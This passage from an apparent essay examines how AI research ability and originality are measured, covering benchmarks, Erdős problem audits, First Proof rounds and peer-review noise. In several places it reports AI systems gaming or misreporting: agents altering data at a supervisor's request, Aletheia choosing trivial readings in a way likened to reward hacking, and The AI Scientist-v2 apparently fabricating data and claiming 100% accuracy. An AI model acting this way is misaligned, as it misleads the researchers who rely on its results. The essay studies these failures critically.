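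Individual tasks show clearer departures from the expected order. Each is labeled easy, medium or hard. In one easy task, a supervisor tells the agent to change a measured accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 because the hypothesis predicted it. In one hard task, the agent has to explain why a language model started to repeat itself after a software update. Of the 20 combinations of model and harness, 8 passed the easy task and 11 passed the hard one.

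This exception is partly due to how the test marks answers. The model Kimi K2.6 left the data alone and wrote that altering it would be scientific misconduct. It failed because the marking program also required a phrase such as "cannot" or "will not", and Kimi K2.6 had written "I did not make this change" in its letter. A human examiner would have passed it. Correcting the faulty marking would bring the result closer to the expected order.

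Another failure, harder to explain away, came when agents had to review a paper whose results all ended in the same digit, a likely sign of fabrication. Nearly every agent overlooked the pattern and criticized minor flaws instead. Opus 4.7 noticed it in one harness, Claude Code, but missed it in the other two. Wang and colleagues consider the pattern obvious to a human reader, and I think most researchers would agree once they looked at the numbers.

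Contributors started from difficulties they had met when using agents for their own work, and looked for tasks that people find easy and agents find hard. The benchmark is good evidence that exceptions exist, but it can't show how common they are, because the tasks aren't a fair sample of research. The "open-ended" tasks in its top stage are also much more modest than open problems in mathematics, since a program marks every answer and almost every task takes an agent less than ten minutes.

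The results also show why partial and full scores must be reported separately. Each task has several checks, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. The best agent passed 89.7% of the checks but completed 68.3% of the tasks. The two scores can also rank agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed more checks than Qwen-3.6-Plus in the Hermes Agent harness (82.8% against 80.5%) but completed fewer tasks (52.4% against 61.4%). The full score is the relevant one for a step in which one error spoils the work, such as spotting fabricated data.

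### How long a task takes

METR's time horizon tries to put tasks of many kinds in one order by using the time they take people. METR first records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a success curve like the one that Zhou and colleagues use, with the logarithm of that time in place of the demand level:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

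Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. It then completes about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore still fails some shorter tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, so the model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

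The measure is useful because the time a person needs has the same meaning for every task people can do, and because it has no fixed maximum. But it needs long tasks, because once a model completes nearly all the tasks in the collection, h becomes as uncertain as an ability score above level 5.

Task length is also a poor measure of originality. A model is more likely to fail at ten hours of checking references than at one, but only because errors accumulate. By contrast, the step that solves a famous problem may take only a few minutes to explain. For an open problem, there is no human completion time to measure, because nobody has solved it yet.

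METR's published records allow a direct check of order in one area. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* arranges them as a grid of 37 systems and seven machine-learning engineering tasks, with success or failure for each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.97, Claude Opus 4.5 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.45. Seven pass-or-fail results could not average 0.97, so the figures must pool repeated attempts, and calculating a coefficient of reproducibility would first require a rule for how many successes count as a pass. Because the seven tasks are all of roughly the same kind, they could show whether some engineering tasks are consistently harder than others, but not whether systems master routine tasks before recall, or recall before discovery.

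### Faulty questions

The scoring method alone can make AI systems appear to reach the tiers out of order. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) tested four language models on tasks in 35 skills and found that average scores rose with difficulty, from 53.2 on easy tasks to 59.0 on medium and 61.0 on hard ones. All four models showed this pattern. It arose because the scoring method rewarded length, and hard tasks drew longer, more structured answers that earned more points for completeness and reasoning.

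Errors in individual questions are more common and harder to spot. Epoch AI corrected errors in FrontierMath in 2026. SWE-bench, which uses hidden tests to check a system's repairs to real software faults, also had flawed tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had professional developers examine a large sample of SWE-bench tasks and discarded about two-thirds of them, because some descriptions left out information a programmer would need and some tests rejected correct repairs.

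A few bad questions can move a system across a boundary. Suppose a test has 50 problems and a pass mark of 50%, and a system gets 24 right, or 48%. The test's maintainers then find that the answer key was wrong for five problems. The system had lost the mark on all five. If they correct the key and three of the system's five answers turn out to be right, its score rises to 27 out of 50, or 54%. If they delete the five problems instead, its score rises to 24 out of 45, or 53%. Either way, the same system now passes.

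Errors in the answer key distort scores most near the top of a scale. Hard questions are more likely to have wrong answers in the key, because few people can check them. Most of the marks that strong systems still lose are also on faulty questions. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that scores 97% has probably memorized some of the mistakes.

### What would settle it

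The evidence so far supports a loose order. Models that do better on one kind of test usually do better on others; otherwise, the fits behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and *GIM* would have failed badly. But the tiers require an order among tasks, and these results only show an order among systems. Some exceptions to a task order are genuine, such as the overlooked fabrication, while a better harness or better marking would remove many others. I would not infer from a system's success on an open problem that it can do a particular routine task reliably. Testing it on that task takes little effort and gives much better evidence.

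A proper test would give the same systems matched tasks at every tier within one field, with the same harness, tools and time limits. Number theory would be a good choice. Examiners could start from open problems that at least one system has solved, and list the calculations, known theorems and standard arguments that each solution used. They would then write new tasks of the same kinds and give each task to every system several times. They would have to set the pass marks in advance.

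If a system that solved the open problem kept failing at calculations like the ones in its own solution, that would be a real exception, because no difference in subject or set-up could explain it. Scattered failures that disappeared on a second attempt would be slips, not evidence against a single scale. If the exceptions occurred mainly on problems whose answers a program can check, the search view would have predicted them best.

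The main obstacle is the number of tasks needed. To distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence, an examiner needs about 220 tasks at each tier. Finding that many is easy for calculations and possible for theorems. For open questions, the closest source is the Erdős problems, of which Aletheia's run covered 700, but they vary enormously in difficulty and many belong to other branches of mathematics.

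## Is an apparently new result new?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

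Finding those papers was useful expert recall, but Weil had presented it as solving open problems. A correct answer to a supposedly open problem may look the same whether the system found or remembered a published solution, independently worked out one that was already published, or worked out one that nobody had published.

The five views of grading treat these cases differently. A remembered solution and a new one belong to different tiers on a single scale, so the grade depends on a search of the literature. People who think insight is a different kind of ability will discount any result found to have a source. A rediscovery adds nothing on a scale of significance, but it counts in full in an ability profile because the system did the same reasoning as the first discoverer. It also counts in full under the search view. Simon's group took BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law as evidence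 for their theory, although the law was more than 350 years old.

### Auditing 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems is the fullest record of what happens when people check apparent discoveries. Bloom's website listed all 700 as "open" at the time, but according to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), that label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

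Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia returned potentially correct answers to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. The remaining 13, which were correct as intended, fell into four groups.

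| What Aletheia did | Number | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |
| Worked out a solution that was already in the literature | 4 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Solved part of the problem for the first time | 2 | 654, 1040 |
| Solved the whole problem for the first time | 2 | 652, 1051 |

The success rate depends on what counts as a success and on what it is divided by.

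| Out of | Technically correct (63) | Correct as intended (13) | Partly or wholly new (4) | Wholly new (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 problems | 9.0% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 212 candidate answers | 29.7% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 200 gradable answers | 31.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 63 technically correct answers | | 20.6% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 13 answers correct as intended | | | 30.8% | 15.4% |

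A mathematician deciding whether to read Aletheia's answers needs the second or third row, where about one answer in sixteen was correct as intended. The best figure for how often Aletheia solves open problems is 0.6%, from the first row. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against using 13 out of 700 for this purpose, because the 13 include retrieved solutions and the 700 are open only according to the website's labels. At least nine of the 700 were not open, and those nine make up more than two-thirds of Aletheia's 13 successes.

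The number of new solutions has also fallen over time. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the first report on the run, gave five and mentions an earlier count of nine. By March 2026 the count was four, because the solution to problem 935 had turned out to be a rediscovery. (The March paper still grades that solution A0 elsewhere, as if it were new.) The count fell each time because of literature searches, rather than mistakes in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues therefore call their count an upper bound. They find it highly plausible that people had already found the remaining solutions but had not thought them important enough to publish.

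Two of the rediscoveries show how a solution can go unnoticed. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980, is nearly identical to a problem from the 2012 contest to select China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. GPT-5.2 Pro, helped by another AI system, later found the same counterexample as Aletheia. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally consider the Erdős problems that AI systems solved around that time relatively easy.

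Feng and colleagues write that human mathematicians very rarely publish a result that was already known. Their explanation is that the AI solutions are often so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. Searching for earlier versions was the longest and hardest part of the audit, harder than checking the proofs. This work is likely to grow. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), groups of agents wrote so many notes, drafts and proofs within a few weeks that the two researchers would need months to review them all fully.

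### Copying without knowing it

Feng and colleagues warn that in mathematics a model may reproduce something it absorbed in training without acknowledging the source. They call this "subconscious plagiarism". In a similar case in music, an American judge ruled in 1976 that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from an earlier hit, "He's So Fine".

For the four rediscoveries, the researchers read Aletheia's reasoning logs and concluded that it had not taken its solutions directly from the published ones. Reading a log can rule out some kinds of copying, such as opening the paper during the run, but not the possibility that the model saw the solution in training, perhaps in a later text that used it without naming the source. Checking the proof by computer doesn't help either, since that establishes only that the proof is correct.

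Comparing the model's proof with the published one gives some evidence of whether the model recalled it. Suppose an examiner initially thinks recall and fresh discovery are equally likely. Suppose also that a recalled proof would follow the published argument 90% of the time, and a fresh one 40% of the time, because some theorems have one natural proof. A match then raises the probability of recall from 50% to about 69% (0.45 / 0.65), while a difference lowers it to about 14% (0.05 / 0.35). On these invented figures, a different proof is good evidence of fresh work, but a matching one is only weak evidence of recall. Problem 281 turned out to have an earlier solution in the literature, but the AI solution used a different argument.

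There is also no sharp line between recall and discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 is in between, because it is new but follows immediately from published results. Mathematicians also build on what they have read, so a grading scheme that denied credit for using known techniques would leave very little human mathematics in the top tiers. Readers need the source to be acknowledged so that they can judge how large a step the model took beyond it.

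### The easiest reading of a question

Of the technically correct answers, 50 (79%) were pointless. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer, even if a specialist would see at once that nobody meant it that way. For example, if a question asks for a set of whole numbers in which no two members add up to a third, the set containing only the number 1 meets the condition but is useless. Feng and colleagues compare this tendency with reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

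People were partly to blame, because they had not told Aletheia which conventions the website uses for technical terms, and several of the listed questions contained mistakes. For example, Aletheia correctly solved the nontrivial version of problem 75 stated on the website. The website had copied that version accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the question there.

This habit makes results look newer as well as better. People rarely publish answers to questions nobody meant to ask, so a literature search finds nothing and the answer appears original. A novelty check therefore has to start with the question's intended meaning.

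### Famous open problems on a fixed budget

Recall is unlikely if specialists have studied an open problem so thoroughly that they would almost certainly know of a solution. Bloom chose 68 such conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 open problems on his website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It has one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

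A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and its total rose to 5.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
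| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, whose maximum is half of 2⁴. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its maximum is about 0.44 of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that the maximum can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction people had found reduced the fraction to about 0.22, and Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. It is very unlikely that everyone who worked on the problem over 95 years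 missed a complete published solution.

The repeated attempts are further evidence against recall. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of problem 126, although Adamczewski and Bloom stress that this is a first impression. A model reproducing a proof from memory would probably have given the same one each time. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, which is consistent with either recall or original reasoning.

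Recall has also become a less plausible explanation for some announced results. In August 2026 OpenAI presented ten new results, and Bloom, who had rejected Weil's claim ten months earlier, called them "big news", according to SiliconANGLE. But readers can't calculate a success rate from announcements, because companies rarely report their failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of such claims, warns that its list is not a definitive count of open problems solved by AI.

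Success rates on different sets of Erdős problems are also not comparable. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran another proof-searching agent on 353 Erdős statements and resolved nine, about 2.5%. That is close to Astra's 3%, but their set was whatever volunteers had already written in Lean, including variants and parts of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

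The main weakness of FrontierMath Erdős is that failures are hard to interpret. A conjecture may be far beyond any current mathematician, and a few may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. A model may also find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument needs. Scores of zero are also hard to compare, because a system with a 4% chance of resolving each conjecture would fail on all 68 about 6% of the time (0.96⁶⁸).

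The budget also affects which results count. Astra disproved problem 1 during the main run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures, compared with roughly $10,000 for each of the two in the main run.

Even a successful solution doesn't establish that the *ideas* are new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may solve a famous problem. Astra's proof for problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is short and elegant, and counts the same arrangements in two ways. For problem 571, Bloom expects it to take some time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier research.

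### Research questions with unpublished answers

*First Proof* (2026) avoids impossible questions by using ones that mathematicians have already answered. The mathematicians contribute questions from their own research, together with short proofs that have never appeared online. There have been three rounds of ten questions each.

| Round | Who ran the AI systems | Who judged the answers | Main result |
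|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The participants | Informal discussion, without official grades | Aletheia 6, OpenAI 5 |
| May and June 2026 | The organizers | 30 expert referees | At least one of four systems passed on 7 questions |
| October 2026 | The organizers | Two or three referees for each answer | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

The first round was an informal experiment. Aletheia's figure counts the better of two runs on each question, as judged by a majority of the experts its developers consulted. Two of seven experts rejected one of the six answers. OpenAI first claimed six answers, but one soon turned out to be wrong. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI says that people picked the best of a few attempts for some questions. A sketch of the answer to one question was already online.

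The organizers tightened the rules for the second round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran the systems themselves, without human help, and hid from the referees which system had written each answer. Beforehand, they tried candidate questions on several models and dropped two because the answers followed quickly from published results. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. At least one of the four systems gave a passing answer to each of seven questions. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

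One question from this round shows that producing an unpublished answer can be close to recall. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper Möbius band (a strip joined end to end with a half twist) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For *First Proof* he posed a variant in which the material may stretch in some directions and shrink in others. To solve it, a system would have to invent its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and adapt it. Schwartz wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several answers copied his wording, in places line by line, and reused his terms and labels without citing him.

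Adapting the proof took more than retrieval, but Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his paper could do it fairly quickly. Anyone who did not know the paper might have worked on the problem for years. The same answer could therefore deserve a high or a modest grade, depending on whether the system had access to the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems generally did best on questions that resembled published results.

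They also found arguments that differed from the human solutions on three questions. On one, about equations for a quantity that changes randomly over time and space, a system's new approach impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a question in metric geometry, although its author, Larry Guth, had found a proof in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it.

*First Proof* published the third round's results in October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the questions. ProofCouncil's score of 9 does not establish an improvement over the previous round's 7, because the questions were new and the 7 combined several systems. Its lead over Astra may also be due to chance, since two systems that each solve 80% of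 such questions on average would differ by two or more in about 39% of ten-question rounds. ProofCouncil and Astra both had web search, so they could look for related papers as well as draw on those in their training data.

Unlike an open problem, each of these questions has a known answer and a rough difficulty, so a failure can't be blamed on an impossible question. But the questions haven't had decades of attention from specialists, so an overlooked solution is more likely. They also cover only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has found the question and the concepts needed to state it.

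### Models with a cutoff date

A new framework is much harder to test for, because people may need decades to recognize its value. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested using one whose value people already know. Developers would train a model only on text from before about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The seven tests in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* also withhold a known discovery from the system.

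Relativity would be new to the model, though people had already discovered it. Barkeshli and colleagues accept discoveries of this kind, and count a theorem as new to an agent if the agent cannot easily prove it from what it already knows. By this standard, relativity would be a real discovery for the model, provided the theory was far from anything in the model's training data.

This makes the choice of cutoff date important. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would therefore start with some of his best ideas about gravity. A cutoff at the end of 1904 would exclude all his papers on relativity, so the target could be special relativity, which he published in 1905. But Lorentz had published most of the equations by the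 end of 1904. For either target, the examiner would have to say in advance which step the model must take by itself.

Later knowledge could also leak into the training data. A scanned book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960, and the library catalogue may give only the earlier date. The examiners are another source of hints, because they know which of the many puzzles of 1911 turned out to matter. For example, a prompt that mentions the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and asks whether space might be curved already contains much of what Einstein had to work out.

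A negative result would be ambiguous too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models, so the model might fail because it was generally weak. Examiners could check this by giving the model university physics exams from the period. If it failed those, its failure to find relativity would not be evidence that it lacked insight.

A positive result would be convincing only if the model also chose its own best theory. If it wrote 10,000 theories and the examiners picked out the one that resembled Einstein's, they would have supplied the judgement that made his idea valuable.

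Nobody seems to have run the relativity test at full scale, so it has no results to compare with those of the other designs. A smaller version is possible with existing models, since each has a training cutoff. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, moved four problems that people or AI systems resolved in 2026 into a separate set for rediscovery. A model whose training data end before then, and which has no web access, can attempt them without having seen the solutions. The collection's reviewers still had to remove one problem because its answer was already in the literature. The method can test for new proofs, but the gap between the model's knowledge and the answer is usually months of progress in a field rather than a change of framework.

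### Which test separates recall from discovery?

Famous open problems are currently the best way to distinguish new results from overlooked old ones, provided the system succeeds. Decades of attention make an overlooked solution very unlikely, so Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem is much stronger evidence of discovery than Aletheia's solution to an obscure one. When a system fails, *First Proof* is more informative, because somebody has already solved every question in it. Of the three, only the relativity test is aimed at new frameworks, but nobody has run it, so we can't yet use it to judge whether machines produce them.

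None of these tests shows how much of a new proof the model took from its training data. The most direct test would be to remove a source from that data and see whether the model loses the ability. For Schwartz's question, a developer could train one model with his 2025 paper and another without it or anything that discusses it, then turn off web search and give both the same budget. If only the first model could solve the problem, the ability depended on that paper.

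Training a large model just for this would be expensive, but developers train new ones anyway. Before the next run, a company could select a few hundred recent papers at random, exclude half of them from the training data along with the texts that discuss them, and ask mathematicians to write variants of the theorems in all the papers. The difference in the model's success rate between variants from the included and excluded papers would measure how much it relies on having read the original.

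## Can originality be judged reliably?

A literature search can show that an idea is new, but a person has to judge whether it is valuable. If two panels of experts would put the same work in different tiers, a system's grade depends partly on who reads its output.

### A blind comparison of ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from experts and a language model. The experts were 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each had ten days to write one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as bias or factual errors. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest.

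All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas that a person picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
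| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The lead was moderate, at 0.8 points or about 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea gives a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The experts also did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

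The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at one major AI conference and 71.9% at another. With more than 100 reviews in each group, much of this noise averages out, so the study can compare the groups, but it can't reliably grade a single idea, which assigning a tier requires.

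### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Humans wrote 19 of the ideas and the AI wrote 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. A panel of 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

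| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. They also finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better.

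Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simple ones. In six projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

For a grading scheme, the fall in novelty scores matters most, because running an experiment doesn't change whether somebody has already published the idea. Progress in the field in the meantime probably doesn't explain the fall, since it should have affected the human ideas too, and their novelty score hardly changed. Perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of the whole project, or perhaps a finished paper made the overlap with earlier work easier to see. Either way, experts' novelty scores for a proposal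 poorly predict the scores they would give the finished work.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, and nobody seems to have repeated the blind comparison with a model from 2026. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of ideas that models produce with the range in published papers. This is useful because a reviewer who sees one idea at a time can't tell when a model keeps proposing the same one. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct.

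### Two committees, one paper

Peer review of human research gives a baseline for how much experts disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

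Agreement on 77% of papers sounds respectable, but most of it is agreement to reject. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would agree on about 65%. A common way to correct for chance is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For NeurIPS 2021, κ is about 0.34. Roughly half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

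The committees agreed much less about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that this is only 8% better than random choice, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. They point out that these selections also depend on whether a paper will interest a broad audience, so the selections don't measure originality alone. Still, the result suggests that a small top tier defined by expert opinion may be unreliable.

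Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When the organizers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48% of responses that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. In some cases only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work, so some of the disagreement came from problems that a more careful reader could have caught.

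Some of the remaining disagreement between reviewers is probably unavoidable. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) split each 2014 review score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of strictness, about half of the variation came from shared quality and about half from individual opinion.

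The problem is long-standing and affects more than one conference. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that two committees would have disagreed 20% to 25% of the time at ICLR, another large AI conference, between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better.

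*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The reviewers had therefore failed to notice even that the work was already published, which can be checked against the record.

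### AI-written papers under review

Several companies have tested their systems by sending AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. People had contributed to Carl's papers to varying degrees, so the acceptances don't show what Carl can do alone.

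An acceptance is weak evidence of originality because a system can produce many papers cheaply and reviews are noisy. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed some of the same papers, and a paper that one rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. If a company submitted ten papers that each had a 15% chance, at least one would be accepted about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The company could then announce the acceptance without disclosing the rejections.

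Reviewers may also be unable to see the most serious faults. Undark describes a test in which Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2 data with deliberate errors that made perfect accuracy impossible. The system sometimes reported 100% accuracy anyway. In some cases, it had apparently made up data and stated that it used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to check the code and logs as well as the paper.

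*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers who knew the question thoroughly instead of anonymous ones. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it already has. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

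| | Personas | Data tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The personas paper received its highest mark for originality. Both graders said the agents started with hypotheses like the graders' own, and both were impressed by the literature reviews. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and poorly designed tests, and presented weak negative results as findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The agents failed largely at deciding which idea deserved more work, and a score for the initial idea would not have reflected that.

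The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept this limitation but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and the specific faults that the graders listed make bias an unlikely explanation for the rejections. But the study had only two papers and one grader for each, so it can't show how closely other experts would agree.

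### Language models as judges

AI systems can write thousands of proposals, and having experts review them all costs too much, so developers often use language models as judges. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, ranks its own hypotheses. Developers usually validate such a judge by giving it work that people have already assessed and checking how often its assessments match theirs.

For their 2024 study, Si and colleagues paired accepted ICLR papers with rejected ones and asked models to pick the accepted paper in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, so they used it to rank the agent's ideas. They later tested whether Claude and other judges could tell the study's top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter, as ranked by the experts' average scores. Claude's accuracy fell to 53.3%, and the reviewer built into Sakana's first AI Scientist scored 43.3%. Judging by the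 percentages, the test seems to have used about 60 ideas, which would give a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so none of the judges was clearly better or worse than guessing.

A judge validated on one kind of work can fail on another. Finished papers contain clues to their quality, such as strong results and thorough comparisons, that proposals mostly lack. ICLR also publishes its decisions, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

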